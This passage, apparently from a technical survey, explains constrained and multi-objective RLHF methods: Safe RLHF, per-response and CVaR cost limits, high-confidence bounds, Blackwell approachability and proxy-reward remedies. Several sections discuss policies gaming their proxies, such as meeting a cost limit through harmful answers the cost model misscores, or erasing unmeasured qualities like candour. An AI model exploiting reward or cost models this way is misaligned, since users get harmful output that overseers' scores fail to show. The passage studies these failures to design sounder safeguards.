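A designer can recognise an unreachable floor by plotting the multiplier and the shortfall together. If the multiplier keeps growing but the shortfall has stopped shrinking, more pressure is no longer producing more harmlessness. That could also mean that training has got stuck. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes infeasibility to two causes, imperfect training and badly designed constraints. In a simulated emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps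 broke its constraint, and training for 10,000 steps largely solved the problem. To check for an unreachable floor, the designer can train for harmlessness alone for a while. If even that policy stays below 0.95, the floor is probably out of reach for this model, data and algorithm.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) includes a recovery step that ignores the reward for one update and only reduces the violation. This helps a policy that has strayed outside the limits, but if no policy can meet them, the designer has to relax the threshold. Lowering the floor to 0.85 would allow a mixture with a helpfulness of 0.35, and each further reduction of 0.01 would allow another 0.01 of helpfulness.

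The designer can also treat the floor of 0.95 as a target rather than a requirement, and penalize any shortfall. If the penalty is a fixed number of points of helpfulness per point of shortfall, the problem becomes a weighted sum again, and training goes to A when that number is below 1 and to C when it is above 1. A penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall gives a compromise. With a penalty of 2 × shortfall², the best policy has a shortfall of 0.25, a harmlessness of 0.70 and a helpfulness of 0.50.

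### Safe RLHF

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied constrained training to language models, which they believe was its first use in RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They used a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, and counted responses with a cost above zero as harmful.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they put a limit on the average cost. The policy update maximised

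(reward − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already proposed rescaling of this kind, because large swings in the multiplier can make training unstable. The multiplier itself followed the rule

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

which keeps it above zero. In the first round, for example, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 5 points over the limit would have raised λ to about 1.05 in one update.

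In each of three rounds, the current model answered prompts, raters labelled the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the policy. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. They limited average cost to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the other two, which left a margin below the border.

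On the evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human raters' comparisons put the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4's judgements gave gains of 245 and 268 points respectively. These results reflect all three rounds, including the new prompts and labels, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

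In a narrower comparison, Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier against fixed weights. They trained policies on reward − ν × cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

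In theory, some fixed weight should match the constraint. The best constrained policy is also the best policy for a weight equal to the final multiplier, and a KL penalty makes the best policy for each weight unique. Safe RLHF's lead must therefore come from how training proceeded or from a final multiplier that was not among the seven weights. Even so, the designer got a better result without having to guess the weight.

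*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) took up the same problem with DPO. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) split it into two ordinary training runs. If r is the helpfulness reward and g the safety score, the best constrained policy has the form

π ∝ π_ref × exp((r + λg) ÷ β) = [π_ref × exp(r ÷ β)] × exp(g ÷ (β ÷ λ))

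Up to a constant for each prompt, the part in square brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model for a second run on safety, with a KL penalty of strength β ÷ λ. The developer can also reverse the order. Either way, the developer needs to know the right λ in advance, whereas Safe RLHF finds it during training.

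### Proofs of convergence

Safe RLHF did not prove that its alternating updates would reach the best policy within the limit. Liu, Kline and Wei proved this in April 2026 for a related *primal-dual* method, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. Their method has no reward models. It estimates the difference in score between stretches of behaviour from the share of raters who prefer each one.

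The proof relies on the *Slater condition*, which requires some policy to beat the threshold by a positive margin ξ. This rules out the runaway multiplier, because the right multiplier can then be no larger than

(reward of the best policy within the limit − reward of the policy with the margin) ÷ ξ

With a harmlessness floor of 0.50, C has a margin of 0.40, and the bound is (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 1, which equals the correct multiplier. A designer who knows only that helpfulness lies between 0 and 1 can cap the multiplier at 1 ÷ ξ, where ξ is the margin. This cap is 2.5 for a floor of 0.50 and 100 for a floor of 0.89, so it becomes less useful as the floor approaches the highest achievable level.

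Under this condition, both the loss of reward and the violation of the threshold shrink at least as fast as a constant times

1 ÷ √T + L × √(log M ÷ M) + γ^H ÷ (1 − γ)

The first term falls as the number of training rounds, T, increases. The second falls as the number of raters per question, M, increases, and its factor L measures how far errors in the raters' estimated preferences can distort the scores. The third comes from cutting off each stretch of behaviour after H steps, where γ is the discount factor applied at each step. As in the cycle A, A, C, the guarantee covers the average over all rounds, not the last policy.

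The other assumptions are far from language-model training. The proof requires finitely many situations and actions, a separate parameter for every combination of the two, and a known curve relating scores to raters' choices. In every round, raters must also compare behaviour starting from every such combination. A second version of the method needs fewer comparisons but converges more slowly, because its first term shrinks only as 1 ÷ T^(1/4). Liu, Kline and Wei tested both versions on a simulated problem with 10 situations, 4 actions and artificial raters. For the faster-converging version, most of the gain in reward came from increasing the number of raters from 16 to 64, and 256 raters did hardly any better than 64.

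How much data a constraint requires depends on how strictly the designer enforces it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied problems with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode. If the policy may miss both the best reward and the constraint's limit by a small amount ε, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³ ÷ ε² episodes, about as many as learning without any constraint. If the policy may not violate the limit at all, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵ ÷ (ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the limit. Halving that margin quadruples the data required, because the algorithm has to aim for a stricter limit than the real one to allow for its own estimation errors, and a small margin leaves little room for this.

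### Thresholds that are themselves uncertain

All these methods assume the threshold is known. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider cases where it isn't known in advance, such as a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws or the safe dose of a new drug. Their algorithm receives a noisy sample of the threshold at each step and averages the recent ones. The averaging window grows over time, which makes the estimate more precise, but old samples still drop out eventually. The algorithm also puts a margin of error around the estimate, and this margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

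The designer then chooses which end of the range to enforce. Suppose the estimated harmlessness floor is 0.50, give or take 0.10. Enforcing the pessimistic value, 0.60, limits helpfulness to 0.60, while the optimistic value, 0.40, allows 0.80 but may let harmlessness fall below the true floor. Zuo and He prove that with either choice, the total loss of reward and total violation over T episodes grow only about as fast as √T, so the average of each per episode tends towards zero.

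Their proof assumes that some policy beats the enforced threshold by a margin, which may not be true early on, when the threshold estimate is uncertain. If the estimate were 0.50, give or take 0.45, the pessimistic floor would be 0.95, and no mixture of A, B and C could meet it. The approach also needs samples of the threshold. On a road, signs and near misses may provide them, but a chat assistant's conversations do not show how much harm its operator ought to accept.

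### Good averages with bad responses

A limit on averages permits the mixture with a harmlessness of 0.50, even though two thirds of its answers come from A. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such constraints soft because they allow very bad events as long as these are rare enough.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and trained it under an average constraint. The training did not make it safer, because the model met the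 constraint from the start.

Their remedy is to count only costs above zero:

reward − λ × max(cost, 0)

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when costs can't be negative, an average limit of zero forbids every costly action. A very safe response then can't offset an unsafe one.

This rule changes the choice among A, B and C. Suppose every answer gets its policy's average scores and the penalty is λ times any shortfall below a harmlessness of 0.50. A then gets 0.90 − 0.20λ, B gets 0.55 and C gets 0.30. Once λ exceeds 1.75, B scores higher than A, C or any mixture. Requiring every answer to meet the floor lowers helpfulness by 0.15 compared with the best mixture that meets it only on average.

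A drawback of the rule is that the Slater condition fails, because no policy can push a non-negative cost below zero. The usual theory of multipliers therefore doesn't apply, so Peng and colleagues treat λ as a penalty that only grows, up to a cap. They concede that making every response safe may be impossible.

The paper compares its method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and stepwise alignment. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model trained with all three methods. GPT-4 and the cost model judged answers to largely different prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

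| Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | none |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
| Stepwise alignment | 4.12 | 53.73 | 24.95 | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's average cost was well within its limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses had a cost above zero. RePO's average cost was much lower, so its advantage may come partly from pushing harder against harm in general. The Alpaca-7B results are better evidence on this point because the average costs were close, at −12.50 for Safe RLHF and −13.85 for RePO. RePO still had more safe responses (96.08 per cent against 90.58). However, that comparison used a Safe RLHF model released by its developers, so the two models differed in more than the rule.

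A less drastic option is to constrain the worst part of the cost distribution. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank a policy's costs from lowest to highest and compare them, rank by rank, with those of the reference model. The weighted sum of the improvements has to reach a set amount. With equal weights, this is close to an ordinary limit on the average cost. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of responses. Only improvements count towards the requirement, so a policy could meet it while getting worse at some ranks. The researchers say such losses typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

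They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same data with Safe RLHF and with seven ways of weighting the ranks. According to the cost model, 97 per cent of responses were safe with the CVaR version and 93 per cent with Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost and was less helpful, as expected from a method that concentrates on the worst cases. Three other versions that gave more weight to high costs reached 96 per cent with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights reached 92 per cent, and one that concentrated on a single rank reached 88 per cent.

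The cost model that scored these responses was also used to train the policies. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini compared each version with Safe RLHF. It preferred the CVaR version's answer in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. This gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The evidence of a lead over Safe RLHF was strongest for a version whose weights grow as a power of the cost's rank, which was preferred in 30.4 per cent of comparisons, against 20.7 per cent for Safe RLHF.

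### Limits on a score and limits on harm

Per-response and tail constraints still limit only the cost model's score, so they limit harm only as far as the score tracks it. Dai and colleagues' cost models give some responses a score with the wrong sign, so a policy could satisfy the limit partly by producing harmful responses that the model scores as safe. The results for Alpaca-7B hint at this mismatch between score and harm. The cost model rated more of Safe RLHF's responses safe than stepwise alignment's (91 per cent against 81), while GPT-4 reversed the order (51 against 60), though again on largely different prompts.

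The simplest protection is a margin. *Constrained Policy Optimization* limits an upper bound on the cost rather than the cost itself, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) notes that a threshold may already include some slack. If the harmlessness score could be 0.10 too high, a designer who needs a true average of 0.50 can set the floor at 0.60. This lowers the helpfulness of the best mixture from 0.70 to 0.60. But the designer has to know how large the error can get, and the error may grow as the policy moves away from the cost model's training responses.

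Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, calculate a margin for one source of error, the limited number of test prompts. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit. Then they compute an upper bound on the average cost from the prompts they set aside:

bound = average cost + t × standard deviation ÷ √m

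where m is the number of responses and t depends on the confidence required. Suppose the average cost is −0.6, the standard deviation is 6 and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence. With 400 responses the bound is about −0.1, so the policy passes a limit of zero. With 100 responses it is about 0.4, and the policy fails. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. This is also a sensible response to an infeasible threshold, since the developer is not left with a policy like C that has given up helpfulness and still falls short.

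Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy above the limit is no greater than the level the designer chose, if the sample is large enough for the usual normal approximation. The guarantee covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test, not individual responses, new kinds of prompt or mistakes by the cost model. They trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a policy can pass the test with a limit of zero with high confidence even though nobody knows how much harm a cost of zero represents.

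## Aiming at a target that may be out of reach

A constraint works badly when no policy can meet it. With a harmlessness floor of 0.95, the Lagrange multiplier kept growing and training settled on C, the least helpful of the three assistants. Another family of methods is designed to bring the average reward vector as close as possible to a target set. The designer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the target is achievable, because if it isn't, the average should still end up near the closest achievable point.

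### Blackwell's theorem

The theory behind these methods comes from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956. It concerns a game with many rounds. In each round, a player and an opponent each choose an action, and the two actions determine a list of scores. The player wants the average of these lists over all rounds to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does. The opponent stands for anything outside the player's control, such as the weather for a heating system. The target set must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

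The theorem's condition uses half-spaces, where a half-space is all the points on one side of a straight line, or of a flat surface if there are more than two scores. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) states that the player can approach the target if and only if, for every half-space containing the target, the player has an action, possibly randomised, whose expected scores lie in that half-space whatever the opponent does.

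A half-space is the set of points where some weighted sum reaches a given value, so the condition involves only one weighted sum at a time. This leads to a procedure that the player repeats in every round:

1. Average the reward vectors of all the rounds so far.
2. Find the point of the target nearest to this average.
3. Subtract the average from that point and use the differences as weights.
4. Choose the action with the highest weighted sum, assuming the worst from the opponent.

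Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, explain geometrically why this works. Draw the line that touches the target at the nearest point, at right angles to the direction of the weights. If the target is approachable, the new reward vector falls on the target's side of this line and pulls the average towards it. Let dₜ be the distance after t rounds, and let R be the largest possible distance between one round's vector and the nearest point. Expanding the square gives

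(t + 1)² × dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² × dₜ² + R²

because the remaining term is zero or negative when the new vector falls on the right side. Adding up the rounds gives dₜ ≤ R ÷ √t, so cutting the distance to a tenth takes at most about 100 times as many rounds.

### The three assistants

A developer who trains an assistant on a fixed mix of prompts faces no opponent. Each action is a whole policy, and the target is approachable exactly when it shares a point with the achievable set. Suppose the designer wants scores of at least 0.70 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and starts with A.

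| Round | Policy | Average so far | Nearest point of the target | Distance | Weights for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.90, 0.30) | (0.90, 0.70) | 0.40 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | C | (0.60, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.14 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | A | (0.70, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.20 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | C | (0.60, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.14 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5 | A | (0.66, 0.54) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.16 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

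After the first round, helpfulness is already high enough, so all the weight goes to harmlessness and C is the best reply. The average then reaches (0.60, 0.60), the achievable point nearest to the target. With equal weights, A and C tie, and the table shows the case where the designer picks A. Each later policy moves the average less, so the swings around (0.60, 0.60) shrink toward zero.

The second round also proves that the target is out of reach, which a growing multiplier does not. With equal weights, every point in the target has a weighted sum of at least 0.70, while the best policy reaches only 0.60. No mixture of policies can have a higher weighted sum than the best policy, so no mixture reaches the target.

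The result depends on the units, because a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness count equally toward the distance. If the designer measured helpfulness on a scale twice as long, the nearest achievable mixture would be (0.66, 0.54) on the original scales. Adding a token limit without rescaling the token counts would make the other two objectives almost irrelevant.

The procedure also never selects B, because B never has the highest weighted sum. If the designer lowers the target to 0.55 on both objectives, B meets it on its own, but the procedure, starting from A, still runs C next and enters the target at (0.60, 0.60). Inside the target all the weights are zero, so any policy is an acceptable next choice.

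### When the payoffs are unknown

Blackwell's original procedure requires the player to know what scores every pair of actions would produce. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) drops this assumption. The player observes scores after each round but has no list of possible scores, and so cannot work out which targets are approachable. The natural goal is then to come as close to the target as the best fixed mix of actions, chosen in hindsight, would have come over the same rounds.

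Mannor and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee this in general. In one of their examples, each action has two costs, and the player wants the larger of the two average costs to be as low as possible. The opponent can choose between two situations:

| Situation | Costs of action 1 | Costs of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Second | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |

Suppose the first situation lasts for 1,000 rounds. The best fixed choice is action 1, where the larger of the two costs is 4, and any other mix does worse. To match that choice in hindsight, the player must choose action 1 almost every time. The opponent then switches to the second situation for another 1,000 rounds. Over all 2,000 rounds, the best fixed choice is action 2, with average costs of (2.5, 2.5). But the player has spent half the game on action 1, and even the best play after the switch leaves the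 average at (3.5, 3.5). If the player had used action 2 from the start and the opponent had never switched, the larger of the two average costs would have been 5.

The usual fallback is a smoothed version of the hindsight goal, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. This goal is always achievable, but in the example it guarantees only that the larger cost will not exceed 4. Always choosing action 1 never does worse than that, and it gives 3.5 when the two situations are equally common. Mannor and colleagues set a more demanding goal. They consider every way to split the overall average into separate phases, assume the player makes the best reply to each phase, and take the worst total result. In the example this gives 3.5.

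Their strategy reaches this goal by playing in blocks of 1 round, then 2, then 3, and so on. Before each block, the player compares the total payoff so far with what the best replies to the earlier blocks would have earned. The difference sets the weights for the next block. An ordinary learning algorithm for a single score then chooses the actions in that block. The remaining error shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

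The impossibility result matters little for training with a fixed set of prompts. It matters more for a system that keeps learning while its users' requests change, because doing well on the early requests may leave the system unable to match the best fixed policy for the whole period.

When there is an opponent, the player also no longer has proof that a target is out of reach. The average may enter the target only because the opponent never played as harmfully as it could. Mannor and colleagues point out that neither their strategy nor the earlier ones determine whether a target was approachable. Even in a known game, deciding whether the player can approach a single point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

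### Projection Optimization

Xiong and Singh apply Blackwell's procedure to language models. Their target is the set of reward vectors whose power mean is at least a constant c. Each entry of a policy's reward vector is its average score on one objective minus a KL penalty. In each round, they find the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary weighted-sum problem. They then average its reward vector with those from earlier rounds and set the new weights from the direction between that average and the nearest point in the target. The method returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

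The designer has to choose c. If c equals the highest achievable power mean, the policy nearest to the target also maximises the power mean. If c is lower, every policy inside the target has a distance of zero, so the method does not favour the better ones. If c is too high, the nearest policy may not be the one with the highest power mean.

For example, suppose a designer uses the minimum score, the extreme case of the power mean, and training can reach (0.60, 0.60), (0.90, 0.50) and any mixture of the two. The highest achievable minimum is 0.60. These are the nearest achievable points for three values of c:

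| c | Nearest achievable point | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | (0.66, 0.58) | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | (0.84, 0.52) | 0.52 |

As c grows, the method comes closer to maximising the plain sum. Xiong and Singh prove that, under the minimum rule with m objectives, the lowest score falls short of the best possible lowest score by at most (√m + 1) times the error in c. For two objectives and an error of 0.10, this allows a loss of 0.24, much more than the 0.02 in the example.

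Measuring distance by the largest single shortfall would remove the problem. With c = 1, the largest shortfall is 0.40 for the point (0.60, 0.60) and 0.50 for (0.90, 0.50), so the balanced point is preferred, as it is for any c of at least 0.60. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of distance for a different target, which is to beat every rival policy with at least a set probability on every criterion. No policy can beat an identical rival more than half the time, so any set probability above one half is out of reach, but raising it further does not change which policy is best.

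Zhang and colleagues chose this target because a language model acting as judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no set of scores can represent such preferences. For each prompt, their algorithm finds the criterion on which the current policy does worst against strong rivals that stay close to a reference model, and trains on that criterion. The resulting 3- and 7-billion-parameter models beat all the baselines in tests of instruction following and general chat.

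Xiong and Singh also prove that their method converges. They bound the gap between the returned mixture's distance to the target and the smallest distance any policy could achieve. When the method learns from a fixed dataset, this gap is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as 1 ÷ √T with the number of rounds T and one that shrinks as 1 ÷ √M with the number of comparisons M for each objective. The result doesn't require the target to be reachable, but it assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the dataset covers those features well. The constants can also be very large. In the version that collects new comparisons during training, they grow with a power of exp(1 ÷ β), and exp(1 ÷ β) is already about 22,000 for a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1.

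### Results with Llama 2

Xiong and Singh tested a different version from the one in the proofs. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B for each objective and used Shi and colleagues' method to combine the copies' output probabilities, so they could change the weights on the objectives without further training. They ran seven rounds and estimated each reward vector from 100 prompts. For stability, they averaged the directions instead of the reward vectors.

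With this change, the final policy comes from a single set of weights instead of a mixture. This would fail with A, B and C, because the averaged weights would keep returning to equality, where A and C tie. The last policy would then be either A or C, which is 0.40 from the target instead of 0.14. A KL penalty makes the real frontier curved, so a small change in weights produces a small change in policy, and a single set of weights can select a balanced policy.

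The table compares the method against fixed weights, combining the copies the same way in both cases. The numbers are distances from the target, so lower is better. The power mean has an exponent of 0.5, and c is 0.5 for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair and 1.3 for the harmlessness and humour pair.

| Weight on harmlessness | With helpfulness: projection | With helpfulness: fixed weights | With humour: projection | With humour: fixed weights |
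|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

The method came closer to the target in every row for helpfulness, often by a wide margin. For humour, it was clearly closer in only two rows, and neither method came near the target.

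The comparison also puts fixed weights at an unnecessary disadvantage. The baseline used the power mean's weights in a plain sum, for which they are generally not the right weights. Since the tested method also ends with one set of weights, a sweep over several sets of fixed weights might have found policies just as close to the target, although projection saves the designer that search.

Using the minimum as the rule, Xiong and Singh compared their method with training that directly maximises the worst objective. Their method's lowest score was higher on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but slightly lower on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146), although they describe their results as better overall.

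The same procedure can serve several groups of users who weigh the objectives differently. Each group gets its own target, and the procedure aims for the region that all the targets share. In seven of ten tests with two groups, it came closer to this region than a version of worst-case training did. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that, in games with an opponent, targets that are achievable separately can be impossible to reach together. In the simpler case of the three assistants, A satisfies a group that wants a helpfulness of 0.80, and C satisfies one that wants a harmlessness of 0.80, but no mixture of the assistants satisfies both groups.

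### Working out what is feasible before acting

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a complete model of its environment, including every situation and action and the probability of each result, rather than having it learn the limits by acting. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a convex set of acceptable expected totals. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each.

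The agent first works backwards from the final situations, where nothing more can be gained or lost. The feasible totals after an action are averages of what can follow it, weighted by probability. The feasible totals in a situation are all the mixtures of the totals for its actions. When the calculation reaches the starting point, the agent knows whether the aspiration is feasible. With A, B and C, it would find that no mixture reaches 0.70 on both objectives, and the designer would learn this before running any policy.

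If the aspiration is feasible, the agent then works forward, setting a new aspiration for the rest of the task after each step. Suppose it should deliver five parcels on average, and its first trip delivers either three or one with equal probability. It can aim for two more after delivering three and four more after delivering one, or for three more in either case, since both plans average five. The agent chooses new aspirations that remain feasible from wherever it ends up, so the expected total is guaranteed to be acceptable, though the total in a single run may not be.

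Exact feasible sets can have very complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues approximate them with simple ones, such as triangles when there are two measurements. The corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies, which they choose so that the shape overlaps with the aspiration.

The agent never maximises a weighted sum of the measurements. Many policies usually meet the aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. At each step it can prefer almost any action, then mix in just enough of other actions to keep the expected total acceptable. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the results predictable or resemble a trusted default policy, but they advise against maximising these criteria too. With a target of 0.55 on both objectives, such an agent could run B if B were closest to the default, whereas Blackwell's procedure would choose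 between A and C until it had reached the target.

The computation needed for the backward calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of situation, action and next situation. This is manageable for a small planning problem, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens at each step has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Dima and colleagues propose estimating the reference policies' totals by reinforcement learning instead, though the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimates are. Early experiments with a single measurement suggested that this approach is workable.

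### From convex problems to neural networks

The methods differ mainly in what the designer must know or be able to compute.

| Method | What it needs | If the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's procedure | The scores for every pair of actions | It approaches an enlarged target |
| Mannor and colleagues | Observed scores and a rule for the best reply | It approaches a target whose size depends on the scores observed |
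| Xiong and Singh | Preference data for each objective, a value of c and the best policy for any weights | It approaches the nearest achievable point |
| Dima and colleagues | A complete model of the environment | It detects this before acting |

The first three methods depend on finding the best reply to a set of weights. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) treats this step of Blackwell's algorithm as an oracle, a subroutine assumed in the proof to always succeed. The designer can find the best of three finished policies by comparing three numbers, but with a neural network the step is a training run that may stop well short of the best policy.

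Paxton makes this point about language models in particular. The theorem assumes a convex target and exact best replies, but developers train neural networks, which is a non-convex problem, and they use learned estimates of value. Most deployed RLHF systems don't use approachability algorithms. Choosing randomly among finished policies makes the achievable set convex again, but the operator then has to keep all of those policies.

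Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025, later revised), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, work out how much imperfect learning can cost. Under their assumptions, the long-run distance from the target is at most the sum of four errors:

- how far the trained policy falls short of the best one for the current weights
- how far the best available policies fall short of Blackwell's condition
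- how far the weights lag behind the correct direction
- an error from dividing continuous operation into cycles, which shrinks as the cycles get longer.

They tested their algorithm on a simulated room whose heating and ventilation had to cope with hostile weather and occupancy. The target limited discomfort, humidity problems and energy cost. After 180 simulated days, the average was 0.064 from the target, compared with 0.116 for fixed equal weights and 0.316 for a Lagrangian method. The lead over equal weights is only about twice its standard error. The Lagrangian method also solved a slightly different problem, since it maximised comfort within limits on the other two objectives.

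On day 120, Misra and colleagues switched to a target with tighter limits on discomfort and humidity but a larger energy budget. The distance fell and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that the policy class had reached its limit, but incomplete training could produce the same curve. The policy in this test was much simpler than a language model, with ten possible actions and a fixed set of features. The bound would be hard to use for a large network because nobody knows the first two errors.

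Incomplete training also makes the proof that a target is out of reach unreliable. Suppose training for harmlessness stops at a policy with scores of (0.30, 0.80) and never finds C. If the target is 0.70 on both objectives, the procedure then settles at a distance of about 0.18 from it, although 0.14 is achievable. A designer who trusted the proof would conclude that the frontier is further from the target than it is. Before lowering the target, it is worth training longer on the final weights alone to see whether the best weighted sum rises.

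## Limiting damage to what is not measured

Floors and targets protect only objectives that have a score. The designer of the three assistants has no score for candour, so training could eliminate candour without any score falling below its floor or missing its target. Other safeguards limit what training may change, how strongly it may optimize a proxy, or how long it may run.

### Holding the other attributes still

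In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maximising an incomplete reward drives the omitted attributes to their lower bounds. The simplest remedy is to forbid the system from changing those attributes. The reward is then the designer's true utility U, with each omitted attribute fixed at its starting value. This reward equals true utility in every state the system is allowed to visit (Proposition 2), so increasing it increases true utility by the same amount.

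Holding unmeasured attributes fixed can rule out any gain. The recommendation service started with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6.78 each for diversity and well-being, which used the whole budget. If diversity and well-being cannot change, the squares of revenue and engagement can add up to at most 8, so revenue and engagement themselves can total at most 4. Utility therefore cannot rise above its starting value of 17.6, although 20 is possible when all four can change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

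### Changing the proxy during training

Their other remedy lets the designer replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the system off. This alone does not guarantee any gain in utility, because a system could increase its reward by raising a rewarded attribute very slightly while destroying a great deal of an omitted one. By Proposition 3, the best guarantee against such a system is no change in utility, which the designer gets by switching it off immediately.

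Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it changes attributes no more than it needs to for the reward it gets. It can still take resources from omitted attributes, but only to spend them on rewarded ones. The designer chooses which attributes to reward by their sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility per unit of budget at its current value, sᵢ. Theorem 3 applies when the designer rewards the J most sensitive attributes and each of them is strictly more sensitive than every unrewarded one. Then, close enough to the starting state, every efficient change that raises the reward also raises utility, because it moves budget to where it adds more utility. The guarantee is local because sensitivities change with the state. For a small move, the gain is proportional to the distance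 moved, while the error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of that distance.

Proposition 4 applies to a sequence of such steps. At each interval the designer recalculates the sensitivities and rewards the J most sensitive attributes. If the system moves slowly enough to stay within the guaranteed region until the next update, every step increases utility. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before utility reaches its maximum.

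Proposition 5 combines the two remedies and reaches the maximum. At each update, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps the rest fixed. In the recommendation service, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being with 0.07. Suppose the designer first rewards revenue and diversity. Their squares add up to 50, so the best values are 5 each. The next update does the same for engagement and well-being, which brings all four attributes to 5 and utility to 20.

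These results assume compactness, a concave utility function and a convex cost function. Neth's more basic objection is that a designer who could do everything these methods require would have little need for a proxy. In the example, the second update rewards well-being, which the designers had left out because they could hardly measure it. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true utility, and it is difficult to hold an attribute constant without observing it.

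### Stopping when things get worse

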